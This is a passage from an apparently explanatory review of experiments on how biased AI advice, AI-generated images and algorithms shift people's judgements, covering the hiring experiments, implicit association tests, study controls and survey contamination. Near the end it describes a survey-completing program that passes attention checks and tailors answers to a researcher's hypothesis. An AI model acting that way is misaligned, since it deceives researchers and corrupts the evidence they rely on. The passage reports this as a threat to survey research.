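With severe advice favouring White men in high-status jobs, p is 0.904, and the chance of being shortlisted is 95 per cent for White men and 55 per cent for non-White men. The ratio of the non-White to the White chance is therefore 0.58, compared with 0.71 under moderate advice and 1.01 with no advice. The ratio could not fall below 0.5 in this task, because even a shortlist with a White majority included one non-White man.

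The task also made the advice easy to follow. Participants had to leave out one of four similar candidates, and the tick was often the only obvious reason to prefer anyone. The results show that biased advice can determine who is chosen when candidates are nearly equal, as is common in hiring. They don't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice.

Participants rated how important the advice had been to them. Among those who called it unimportant, severe advice that fitted the stereotype had changed choices by only 4 per cent on average, while severe advice that contradicted it had changed them by 49.3 per cent. People may recognise a familiar form of bias more easily and discount it. However, only 15 per cent of participants called the advice unimportant, or about 20 people for each combination of job status and direction of advice, and they did so after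 making their choices.

### The implicit association test

To measure predispositions, Wilson and colleagues used an implicit association test (IAT), which infers mental associations from reaction times. Participants pressed one of two keys to sort faces or surnames by race and words such as "competent" and "unskilled" by status. In some rounds, White faces shared a key with high-status words, and in others they shared one with low-status words. Someone who associates White people with high status should be faster in the first kind of round. In simplified form, the score is

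D = (average time in counter-stereotypical rounds − average time in stereotypical rounds) / standard deviation of the times

A person who averages 900 milliseconds in one and 780 in the other, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 0.4. The average scores were 0.26 for White versus Black, 0.40 for White versus Asian and 0.47 for White versus Hispanic, so the typical participant associated White people with higher status.

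In an exploratory analysis, neither these scores nor participants' explicit beliefs about race and status significantly improved predictions of their choices. This may mean that the AI's advice affected everyone alike, whatever their predispositions, but the measures are too weak to establish that.

Five of the eight questions about explicit beliefs began with "As viewed by society". These covered, for example, how competent society considers African Americans. The other three concerned jobs, economic success and education. A person can know a stereotype and reject it, so the answers are a poor measure of prejudice.

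IAT scores usually predict behaviour poorly. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, the IAT's correlations with 250 outcomes averaged only 0.08. A study needs about 1,200 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that small. With 528 people, the chance is about 45 per cent, and detecting whether the score alters people's response to advice would take even more. The null result is therefore unsurprising, even if the IAT predicted behaviour as well here as it usually does.

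Psychologists also disagree about what the test measures. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, analysed data from 2,036 people who took a race IAT twice and found that the associations it measured were not very stable. Either the associations depend on the situation or the test measures them noisily. Participants in the hiring experiment took the test and screened the résumés in one session, so noise is the greater worry in that experiment.

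For *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) brought together researchers with opposing views of indirect measures, including the IAT. Among 2,114 White Americans, self-reported attitudes explained about 45 per cent of the variance in discriminatory behaviour in laboratory tasks, and the indirect measures explained about a further 2.5 per cent.

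Two critics think even 2.5 per cent is too high. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that the statistical model treats two nearly identical versions of the IAT as having nothing in common except the attitude they measure. If they also share quirks of method, the evidence for a separate unconscious attitude is much weaker. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes*, reanalysed the data with a general racial attitude underlying both direct and indirect measures, and found that the indirect measures no longer made a significant unique contribution.

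If the critics are right, the IAT result in the hiring experiment is even weaker evidence about unconscious bias. Asking participants about their racial attitudes would have better tested whether predispositions mattered, because such reports predicted much more than the IAT did in the study by Axt and colleagues.

Both measures also contributed to the model in a second analysis, in the appendix to the hiring paper. The interaction of advice and job status with explicit beliefs accounted for about 10 per cent of the variance that the model explained, and the same interaction with IAT scores for about 6 per cent. Wilson and colleagues conclude that IAT scores may still be useful for prediction.

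Some evidence about predispositions does not depend on either measure. Consistent differences between participants, or between jobs, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in choices. This estimate is rough because there were about three usable scenarios per person, and it would not reflect a bias that all the participants shared.

### How taking the test changed the choices

Participants who took the IAT before screening résumés were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype than those who took it afterwards. For high-status jobs, they favoured Black men 13.0 points more often and Hispanic men 12.7 points more often. For low-status jobs, they favoured Asian men over White men 12.6 points less often. The interaction between task order and job status was significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was.

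There is no clear evidence that the test protected people against biased AI, although the University of Washington reported in a news article on the study that bias dropped 13 per cent and suggested that companies might include such tests in training. The test's effect on stereotypical choices did not differ significantly between kinds of advice (p = 0.62). Some of the advice also recommended choosing against a stereotype, so people who did so were not necessarily resisting the AI.

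The order of the tasks matters most for the no-advice baseline. The published regression uses the no-advice scenarios as its reference point, so its coefficients give the log-odds of a White majority in those scenarios:

log-odds = −0.19 ± 0.16 (job status) ± 0.01 (task order) ± 0.28 (their interaction)

For people who screened résumés for high-status jobs before taking the IAT, all three terms are positive and add up to 0.26, which corresponds to a White majority 56 per cent of the time. The other combinations are calculated in the same way.

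| White majorities without advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Screened résumés first | 56% | 35% |
| Took the IAT first | 42% | 48% |
| Published average | 49% | 41% |

The nearly equal selection without advice thus averages two groups that behaved differently. People who had not yet taken the IAT chose White majorities about 21 points more often for high-status jobs than for low-status ones, as the stereotype would predict. Among people who had taken it, the gap was small and reversed. The estimates are imprecise, and the first gap could plausibly be anywhere from under 10 to over 30 points, but they suggest that participants brought a stereotype to the task.

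Sorting Black and White faces alongside words about competence for five minutes could change people's associations, or make them realise that the study is about race. Measuring a predisposition first can therefore alter the behaviour that researchers want it to explain. Measuring it afterwards has a similar problem, since even a few minutes of choosing between candidates may influence the score. Randomising the order, as Wilson and colleagues did, at least lets researchers see the effect. The cleanest baseline then comes from the people who chose candidates before taking the test.

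### Visible race and careful participants

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, acknowledge that their interpretation assumes people drew on their own beliefs and values when choosing without AI. But even participants who had not taken the IAT could infer a candidate's race from his name and, for non-White men, from the title of a student group. Some may have balanced their choices to avoid looking prejudiced.

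In a 2004 field experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, résumés with White-sounding names got 50 per cent more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names. Wilson and colleagues see the equal selection in their own study as a sign of progress. But the employers in the 2004 experiment did not know that anyone was studying them. Wilson and colleagues used a cover story and a fifth candidate of a third race to hide their study's purpose, but some participants may still have guessed it.

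For high-status jobs, participants chose mostly White candidates 90.4 per cent of the time when severely biased AI advice favoured White men, and 9.3 per cent of the time when it favoured non-White men. Both groups saw the same racial cues, so a general wish to appear fair cannot explain the 81-point difference. The bias induced by the AI is well established, but the size of the participants' own bias remains uncertain. The experiment also cannot show whether the effect lasts once the AI is gone, because no unaided scenario followed the biased ones.

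### Recruiters in Denmark

Recruiters at work are less likely than experiment participants to think about how a researcher will judge them. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system listed 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through the list and then search the database for others, or skip the list and only search.

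The measure of gender bias was the share of women whom recruiters contacted divided by the share of men, with 1 meaning parity.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| Of these, found on the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found in later searches | 0.88 |

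Recruiters who used the AI's list made choices closer to parity than those who skipped it, although the list itself was further from parity than either group's choices. In the American experiment, by contrast, moderately biased advice lowered the ratio for high-status jobs from 1.01 to 0.71.

The recruiters had more scope to correct the AI because they contacted about 23 candidates per vacancy, could add people the AI had not recommended, and chose among candidates who differed in more than a tick or a cross. The ratio also rose from the candidates recruiters viewed to those they clicked on to those they contacted, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to closer scrutiny.

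The Danish comparison is not randomised, however, as recruiters decided whether to use the list partly on the basis of a vacancy's difficulty and industry. Women's relative chances varied by field, from a ratio of 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care, so a slightly different mix of vacancies could account for the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. Kaya and Bogers give this difference as 0.063, but their averages differ by 0.041. The larger figure matches the comparison with later searches.

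The ratio of 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list does not measure only their predisposition either. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, so they could not react to a woman's name. The gap could come from the mix of vacancies, or from CV details that differ between men and women. Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7 per cent of the variance in the ratio, but that figure would not capture a bias they all shared.

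Recruiters who skipped the list had also seen it at the start of the session, so they are not quite a control group without AI. Jobindex could create one by hiding the list for a random half of its vacancies.

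## Judgements of people before and after seeing AI-generated images

Researchers can test whether an AI has changed people's judgement by having them do a task alone before and after seeing the AI's output. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used this method to test whether viewing AI-generated pictures for a few minutes could shift people's choices. Unlike biased hiring recommendations, the pictures contained no advice about whom to choose.

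The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, they saw photographs of a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black) and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them, chosen at random, then looked at headshots of "a financial manager" from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Each of 100 rounds showed three headshots for 1.5 seconds, and 85 per cent of the pictures were of White men. The other half saw fractals (abstract repeating patterns) instead. Everyone then repeated the first task.

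The table shows how often participants chose each kind of person. The last column is the change in the AI group minus the change in the fractal group, in percentage points.

| Person chosen | AI images: before | AI images: after | Fractals: before | Fractals: after | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% | +7.0 |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% | −0.3 |
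| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% | +0.7 |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% | −2.3 |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% | −1.5 |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% | −3.5 |

Statisticians call this calculation a difference-in-differences. For White men it is

(38.20 − 32.36) − (27.28 − 28.42) = 5.84 + 1.14 = 6.98 points

with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 13 points.

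### What the control group removes

Part of the AI group's 5.84-point rise could be drift. The fractal group provides a measure of that drift, as the conversations about pets did in the gun-control experiment. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, attribute such drift to practice, time and experience. The fractal group went through the same number of rounds and chose Black women 2.5 points more often the second time. That increase may be chance, or people may have started to notice how they were choosing.

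Comparing only the second rounds would also be misleading. In that round, the AI group chose White men 10.92 points more often than the fractal group, but it had already chosen them 3.94 points more often in the first round, before anyone saw a picture. Even with random assignment, groups of 50 can differ this much by chance. Subtracting the first-round gap from the second-round gap again gives 6.98 points.

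The first round measures predisposition directly. Across both groups, participants chose White men 30 per cent of the time, nearly twice their share in an even split between six people. An even split isn't necessarily the right answer, though. Glickman and Sharot argue from demographic data that White men are not the normative choice, reporting that 44.3 per cent of financial managers in the United States are men. White men must be a smaller share than that, but participants who saw the AI-generated images chose them 32 per cent of the time before and 38 per cent after, so the figure doesn't show that either rate was too high. The experiment is better evidence that the images changed people's judgement than that they made it less accurate.

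Fractals control for time and practice, but only the AI group saw faces, read about Stable Diffusion and looked at 300 supposed financial managers just before answering a question about financial managers. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. Photographs of real managers with the same mix of race and gender might have had the same effect, in which case the cause would be the mix rather than the use of AI to make the pictures.

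### From people to an algorithm and back

The experiment did not trace where the bias in the pictures came from. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot tracked how a bias passed from people to an algorithm and then to other people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the expressions were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending a sad and a happy photograph in known proportions, so they knew that exactly half the sets were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53.1 per cent of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points.

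The researchers trained an image-recognition algorithm on these 5,000 answers. When it classified 300 new sets, half of which were more sad, it labelled 65.3 per cent of them "more sad". The researchers then retrained it on other labels to find out why the bias had grown.

| Labels used for training | Bias in the labels | Bias in the algorithm's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0 points | 1 point |
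| Correct labels, with 3% switched to "sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers, 63% of them correct | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels, 53% of them "sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

When the labels are random, as in the last row, nothing in the faces helps to predict them. A model's best strategy is then to answer "sad" every time and be right 53 per cent of the time, which turns a small imbalance in the labels into an absolute rule. People's answers were less noisy than random labels but much noisier than correct ones, and the bias grew by an amount in between. A model trained on noisy human ratings can therefore have a stronger content bias than its raters had on average.

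A new group of 50 people first judged 150 sets alone. They then judged another 300, and after each answer they saw the algorithm's answer and could change their own. The main outcome was their first answer to each set, which they could not have copied from the algorithm. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 49.9 per cent at baseline to 56.3 per cent with the algorithm. Within the sets judged with the algorithm, it rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of 50 to 61.4 per cent in the last.

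Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop in which small errors grow, but the experiment ran the loop only once, without retraining the algorithm on the new participants' answers to see whether the bias would grow again. These participants also had hardly any bias left to amplify. Their share of "more sad" answers was 52.2 per cent in the first baseline block but averaged 49.2 per cent in the other four, so the algorithm brought back a bias that practice had removed.

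### The partner's answers and the partner's label

People might have learned the bias because the algorithm's answers were so slanted or because they trusted an algorithm. To test these explanations, Glickman and Sharot ran the last stage with three more groups of 50. One group saw other people's answers instead of the algorithm's. Those people had seen the first participants' answers and said "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, so the bias had not grown significantly when passed between people. Of the other two groups, one was told that the algorithm's answers came from a person, and the other that the people's answers came from an algorithm.

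| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| Algorithm | Person | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| People | Algorithm | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points | 11.3% |

As with the short stories, averaging across the four groups separates the effect of the content from the effect of the label. The algorithm's answers added about 3.5 points more learned bias than people's answers did, a significant difference (p = 0.002). The "algorithm" label added about 2.1 points. This average effect was not significant, but the label's effect changed significantly over the course of the task (p = 0.026).

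People's willingness to change an answer depended more on who they thought their partner was than on the answers they saw. Believing that the partner was an algorithm raised it by about 18 points, while actually getting the algorithm's answers raised it by only 3. In contrast, how much bias people carried over to the next set depended more on the answers. Labels had the opposite effect on stories and summaries, where readers favoured whatever they thought a person had made. Participants may have expected an algorithm to be better than a person at averaging 12 faces.

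The algorithm was more biased than the human partners and probably more consistent, and either or both differences could explain the effect of content. Glickman and Sharot think that consistency makes a bias easier to learn. An algorithm with a bias of only 5 points, like the human partners', would help to test this.

### What a baseline for each person adds and costs

The paper describes recruiting new participants for the swapped-label groups but doesn't mention randomly assigning people to the four groups. This makes the personal baselines more important, because they remove any initial difference in how readily each group said "more sad".

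A baseline can also make an estimate more precise. Suppose there are n people in each group, scores vary between people with variance σ² in both rounds, and r is the correlation between a person's two scores. Then

variance when comparing second rounds only = 2σ² / n

variance of the difference-in-differences = 4σ²(1 − r) / n

Subtracting people's judgements before seeing the images from their judgements afterwards reduces variance if the correlation between the two is above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, researchers without a baseline would need 2.5 times as many participants for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.3, subtracting the baseline adds more noise than it removes.

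Even with a baseline, researchers can't tell which individuals the AI influenced. In the financial-manager experiment, the difference of 6.98 points was 0.46 standard deviations, so individual changes had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If these changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the AI group did not move towards White men, while nearly half of the fractal group, who saw no AI-generated managers, did.

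The first round can itself affect the results. In the emotion task, practice removed most of the bias before the algorithm appeared. The financial-manager task used only ten photographs from each demographic group, so participants may have recognised faces and repeated their earlier choices, which would make the experiment understate the effect. Choosing between people of different races a hundred times may also alert participants to the study's aim, just as taking an implicit association test seemed to change choices in the hiring experiment. Researchers could check for these problems by having a random half of each group skip the first round.

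*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the problem of memory by using different faces and words in the two rounds. Across four experiments, 782 people chose character traits that fitted their first impression of strangers, first alone and then with supposed AI advice that either reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes. All groups chose somewhat stereotypical traits when alone. Reinforcing advice made this bias stronger, and challenging advice reversed it. Practice cannot explain why the groups moved in opposite directions, but the advice was on screen while people chose, so they may only have been following it.

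Allan and colleagues conclude that reinforcing advice spreads more easily than challenging advice. In their second experiment, people's bias with reinforcing advice was 0.46 of the bias in the advice itself, compared with 0.29 for challenging advice. These proportions still include the baseline, which adds to the first figure and subtracts from the second. If the baseline bias was 0.085 on the same scale and both kinds of advice shifted people by 0.375, then

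reinforcing: 0.375 + 0.085 = 0.46

challenging: 0.375 − 0.085 = 0.29

Equally persuasive advice could therefore produce the whole gap. Researchers who measure a predisposition but don't subtract it can still mistake it for a difference in the AI's influence.

### Other faces as the control

Glickman and Sharot report that they replicated the financial-manager result with a slightly different task, but no other team appears to have repeated the experiment. Related studies have used controls that are more similar to the AI pictures than fractals are.

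In AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, participants saw six AI-generated faces and then answered one question, such as what percentage of American accountants are men. Some saw only men, and others saw three men and three women. Both groups therefore saw faces from the same profession and got similar hints about the topic. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

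Four such studies covered the race and gender of people in various jobs, and beards and headcovers among Middle Eastern people. Compared with seeing no pictures, seeing the more varied pictures lowered estimates in all four studies. The one-sided pictures raised estimates in every study except the one on the share of White people in a profession. Labelling the pictures as an artist's work instead of an AI's made no significant difference. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the effect came entirely from the content, but a non-significant result can't establish that the label had no effect.

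Asking each person only once avoids practice and memory effects, but leaves no personal baseline to correct for differences between the groups. The comparison with people who saw no pictures is the weaker one because the researchers recruited those people separately. Lower estimates may also not be more accurate, although AlDahoul and colleagues treat them as less biased. In the varied pictures of chefs, only one face in six was White, which doesn't match the American population either.

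Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, found a different kind of shift. They asked 570 Americans to assess applicants for a customer-support job. Everyone first rated the same four candidates, and these ratings indicate how strict each rater was without anyone having to judge a candidate twice. Participants then rated 12 more candidates with photographs of real people, mixed with eight profiles that had ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces, depending on the group.

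All participants judged the same 12 real candidates. Those who also saw AI-generated faces would have interviewed 72.5 per cent of them, compared with 77.4 per cent in the group with ordinary photographs. They also rated the real candidates about 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 lower for trustworthiness. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

The financial-manager pictures made people more likely to choose the kind of person shown, whereas these AI-generated faces made real people look worse by comparison. Psychologists had found the same effect with attractive photographs long before generative AI. Alvero and colleagues deliberately chose very attractive AI-generated faces, which were rated 5.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.99 for the real ones. The retouching was much subtler, so it cannot show whether equally attractive photographs of real people would have had the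 same effect. Still, real portraits could get lower scores if an evaluator mixes them with generated ones than if raters see them alone.

### How long the change lasts

Glickman and Sharot say they do not know whether the shift lasts. Some evidence suggests that a learned bias at least persists after the AI's advice stops. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants did a simulated medical task with a biased AI and kept making its errors when they later worked without it.

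In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified 60 invented tissue samples with an AI's help and then 25 without it. Warning them that AI can be wrong reduced how much of its bias they adopted. In the third experiment, however, warned participants who had used the AI still made more errors than a control group that never used it. The 25 unassisted samples cover only a short period, and the AI had given participants wrong answers to specific cases, which may leave a stronger impression than briefly shown pictures.

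The effects of AI can last for months in other settings. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which a personalised AI dialogue corrected misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, people who had taken part in the dialogue still held fewer misconceptions than a control group. But the dialogue was designed to change their minds, and it gave them reasons they could remember.

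A later test of the financial-manager effect would also need to follow the control group, which saw fractals instead of AI-generated images. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate online, so the control group would soon see similar pictures outside the experiment. If its rate of choosing White men rose to 34.3 per cent while the AI group's stayed at 38.2 per cent, the difference-in-differences would fall to zero, and the effect would seem to have worn off even though the AI group had not changed back.

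## What the eight comparisons isolate and what they assume

In each of the eight comparisons, researchers change one thing and measure the difference in ratings between the two conditions, assuming everything else is the same in both. The table puts comparisons that vary the same thing next to each other.

| Comparison | What varies | What stays the same | What it isolates | What remains mixed | Assumption most likely to fail |
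|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped author labels | Stated author | Text | Source effect | Quality of the text and tastes that all raters share | Raters notice the label and believe it |
| Rasch models of raters | Rater | Items that several people score | Severity | Fit and noise; quality and shared bias | Enough raters share items to put all scores on one scale |
| Raters from opposing parties | Rater's party | Answers | Gap between the parties' ratings | Real slant and any leaning common to both parties | The parties' neutral points lie on either side of the centre |
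| Edited answers | One feature, such as confidence | Substance | Raters' liking for that feature | Bias and sound judgement, when the feature is useful | The edit changes nothing else |
| Chatbots that agree with the user | How far the chatbot takes the user's side | Topic and mix of users | Change in users' opinions | Arguments, validation and tone | The instructed chatbots resemble ordinary ones |
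| AI-suggested labels | Whether annotators see suggestions | Texts | Change in the labels people give | Being misled and being helped to notice | The control group's labels are a good standard |
| Biased hiring advice | Direction of the advice | Candidates' qualifications | Influence of the advice on choices | Own preferences and the wish to look fair | Choices without advice show people's real preferences |
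| Before and after AI images | Pictures between two rounds | Task and each person's starting point | Change caused by the pictures | Effects of AI-made pictures and of any pictures with the same mix of people | The control pictures differ only in the bias |

The comparison using swapped labels varies the stated source. Those using Rasch models and opposing parties vary the rater, and the one using edited answers varies the content. The comparisons using suggested labels, hiring advice and before-and-after images vary exposure to AI. The comparison using chatbots that agree with the user varies both content and exposure, because the user rates the chatbot's replies and the replies also influence the user's opinions.

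In the terms of the sum from the first section, the differences are roughly

swapped labels: b("human") − b("AI")

opposing parties: (f − s) for Democrats − (f − s) for Republicans

edited answers: q(edited) − q(original)

AI or no AI: a

Every term that is the same in both conditions cancels. This makes the difference easy to interpret, but it gives no information about the cancelled terms. For example, swapping labels can't show how strict a rater is, and a no-AI control can't show how slanted an article is. A study has to vary each component it is meant to estimate, so no single comparison separates them all.

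Adding up results from separate studies does not solve this, because the studies used different people, tasks and scales. The label effect of 16.6 percentage points came from choices between two encyclopaedia introductions, and the 7-point effect of the AI-generated pictures came from choices among six faces.

### A combined design

One study can vary several things at once. The experiment below and all its results are invented.

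In the first session, 400 people say whether they support rent control, and 200 do. They also all score the same ten articles on unrelated subjects for fairness, from 1 (very slanted) to 7 (perfectly fair), without knowing who wrote them. Two of the articles appear twice. The second session is a month later, so that the questions about rent control are no longer fresh in people's minds.

At the start of the second session, half of the supporters and half of the opponents, chosen at random, spend ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for rent control. The others do a word puzzle. Everyone then scores eight articles about rent control, four written by people and four by an AI. Within each set of four, two articles are labeled "human" and two "AI", and the labels are assigned at random for each rater.

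| Invented average scores | Human text, "human" label | Human text, "AI" label | AI text, "human" label | AI text, "AI" label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, puzzle | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Supporters, chatbot | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Opponents, puzzle | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Opponents, chatbot | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Each effect is a difference between two averages of eight cells:

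text effect (AI − human) = 4.05 − 4.65 = −0.6

source effect ("AI" − "human") = 4.15 − 4.55 = −0.4

effect of the chatbot = 4.5 − 4.2 = 0.3

opponents − supporters = 3.85 − 4.85 = −1.0

The first session divides the last figure into severity and fit. On the unrelated articles, opponents averaged 4.8 and supporters 5.0, so 0.2 points are severity, meaning that opponents are stricter whatever the subject. The other 0.8 points are fit, their reaction to articles about rent control.

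The repeated articles provide an estimate of noise. Suppose the difference between a person's two scores for the same article has a variance of 1.0. Both scores contribute equally to that variance, so the noise in a single score has a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

Among people who did the puzzle, supporters rated human-written articles labeled "human" at 5.2, and opponents rated AI-written articles labeled "AI" at 3.2. Of this two-point difference, 0.6 comes from the text, 0.4 from the label, 0.2 from severity and 0.8 from fit.

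Some of these figures are better supported than others. Raters were not randomly assigned to support rent control, so the 0.8 could partly reflect age or income. The text effect shows that these raters found the AI's articles less fair than the human ones. The team would need a check from outside the panel to call that content bias, since all the raters might dislike something harmless about the AI's style.

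The puzzle controls for time spent, but not for the effect of thinking about rent control for ten minutes. A third group that reads the same arguments from a person could control for that. Both groups read the AI-written articles they have to rate, so the 0.3 is the effect of the chatbot, not of the articles.

If each person's average score has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the chatbot's effect is 0.1 and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold for new causal claims, p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The invented result, with a p-value of about 0.003, would meet it. But a team that wanted an 80 per cent chance of meeting the stricter threshold would need about 70 per cent more raters than it would for the same chance of meeting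 the usual one.

### When the effect depends on the rater

In the table, the chatbot raised both groups' scores by 0.3. Suppose instead that it persuades supporters that the articles are fair but annoys opponents.

| Invented average scores | Puzzle | Chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 4.7 | 5.5 | +0.8 |
| Opponents | 3.7 | 3.5 | −0.2 |

The average effect is still 0.3, but only because the panel is half supporters. If p is the share of supporters,

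average effect = 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p) = p − 0.2

With 80 per cent supporters the effect would be 0.6, and with 20 per cent it would be zero. A team with the second panel might report that ratings are not influenced by the chatbot, even though the chatbot shifted the average in both groups.

The gap between supporters and opponents is one point after the puzzle and two points after the chatbot. Removing the chatbot would halve the two-point gap, and giving everyone the same predispositions would eliminate it. The two reductions add up to 150 per cent of the gap because the second point occurs only when both causes are present, and no calculation can divide that point fairly between them.

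Researchers can avoid the question by reporting the effect for each group. If they also want a single figure, they can weight each group's effect by the group's share of the population the ratings are meant to represent. But separate estimates are less precise. In this design, the difference between the two groups' effects has a standard error of 0.2, twice that of the average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect would therefore take four times as many raters.

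### Control raters who already use AI

A no-AI control group sees no AI advice during the experiment, but many of its members will already have used AI outside it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and six in ten read the AI summaries above search results.

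Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, since both should contain about the same share of daily users. But the difference between them now measures the effect of additional AI. Suppose everyday chatbot use had already raised all the raters' scores by 0.2 points before the invented experiment began. The experiment would still find an effect of 0.3, although the total effect of AI on these ratings would be 0.5.

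Comparing daily AI users with people who avoid AI would not recover the missing 0.2, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* reports daily use by 34 per cent of people aged 30 to 49 and 7 per cent of those aged 65 or over.

Raters who often use AI can also see through false labels. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked nine people to judge whether a person or GPT-4o had written each of 60 articles. Five often used language models for writing, and they caught 92.7 per cent of the AI articles on average while rarely suspecting human ones. The other four caught 56.7 per cent but also suspected about half of the human articles, so they were close to guessing. The sample is very small, and the researchers recruited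 four of the five frequent users because they resembled an early top performer. But if the pattern is general, the source effect of −0.4 is an average over raters who believed the false labels and raters who didn't.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI changes human performance. Some of their control groups could use only basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others had access to human experts. The interviewees suggested stating exactly what the control group could use, and randomising separately among people with more and less AI experience. Randomising this way in the combined design would take one more question in the first session, and would also show whether the chatbot had a larger effect on people with less AI experience.

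People may also refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 57 programmers submit over 800 of their own tasks and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In its surveys, 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

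If programmers never submit some tasks, the results are less representative, but the comparison is still fair for the tasks they do submit. Abandoning tasks after they have been assigned to a condition makes the two conditions differ in more than the use of AI. Annotators who have got used to AI suggestions could cause either problem.

### Answers written by AI

Online participants can also ask a chatbot to do the task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys about drones with 250 Americans in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or said they had used AI. In the same five-minute survey, they suspected 8 per cent of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent of 49 on Mechanical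 Turk. Nobody could confirm these suspicions, and some of the Mechanical Turk participants may have said they used AI because they were clicking at random.

Other researchers found a similar rate on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke data from 928 people in three studies between May and July 2025. About 9 per cent submitted answers they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter cheating. According to its simulations, undetected cheating at this level can shrink effects by 10 per cent and raise the required sample by up to 30 per cent.

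A simple model gives similar figures. If a share c of the participants show no effect, the average effect shrinks to 1 − c of its size and the required sample grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − c)². A study would need 21 per cent more people if c = 0.09, but about 38 times as many if c = 0.837, the suspected share on Mechanical Turk, which is too many for any realistic budget.

AI-written answers can also inflate an effect. In *The human-authorship halo*, language models acting as judges favoured text labelled "human" more strongly than people did, so a few hidden chatbots on a panel could make the source effect look larger. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys on its own. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks and could infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported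 it.

Estimates of how often such programs take part in real surveys conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated answers from 11 to 16 per cent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 per cent on the other platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6 to 41 per cent of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform.

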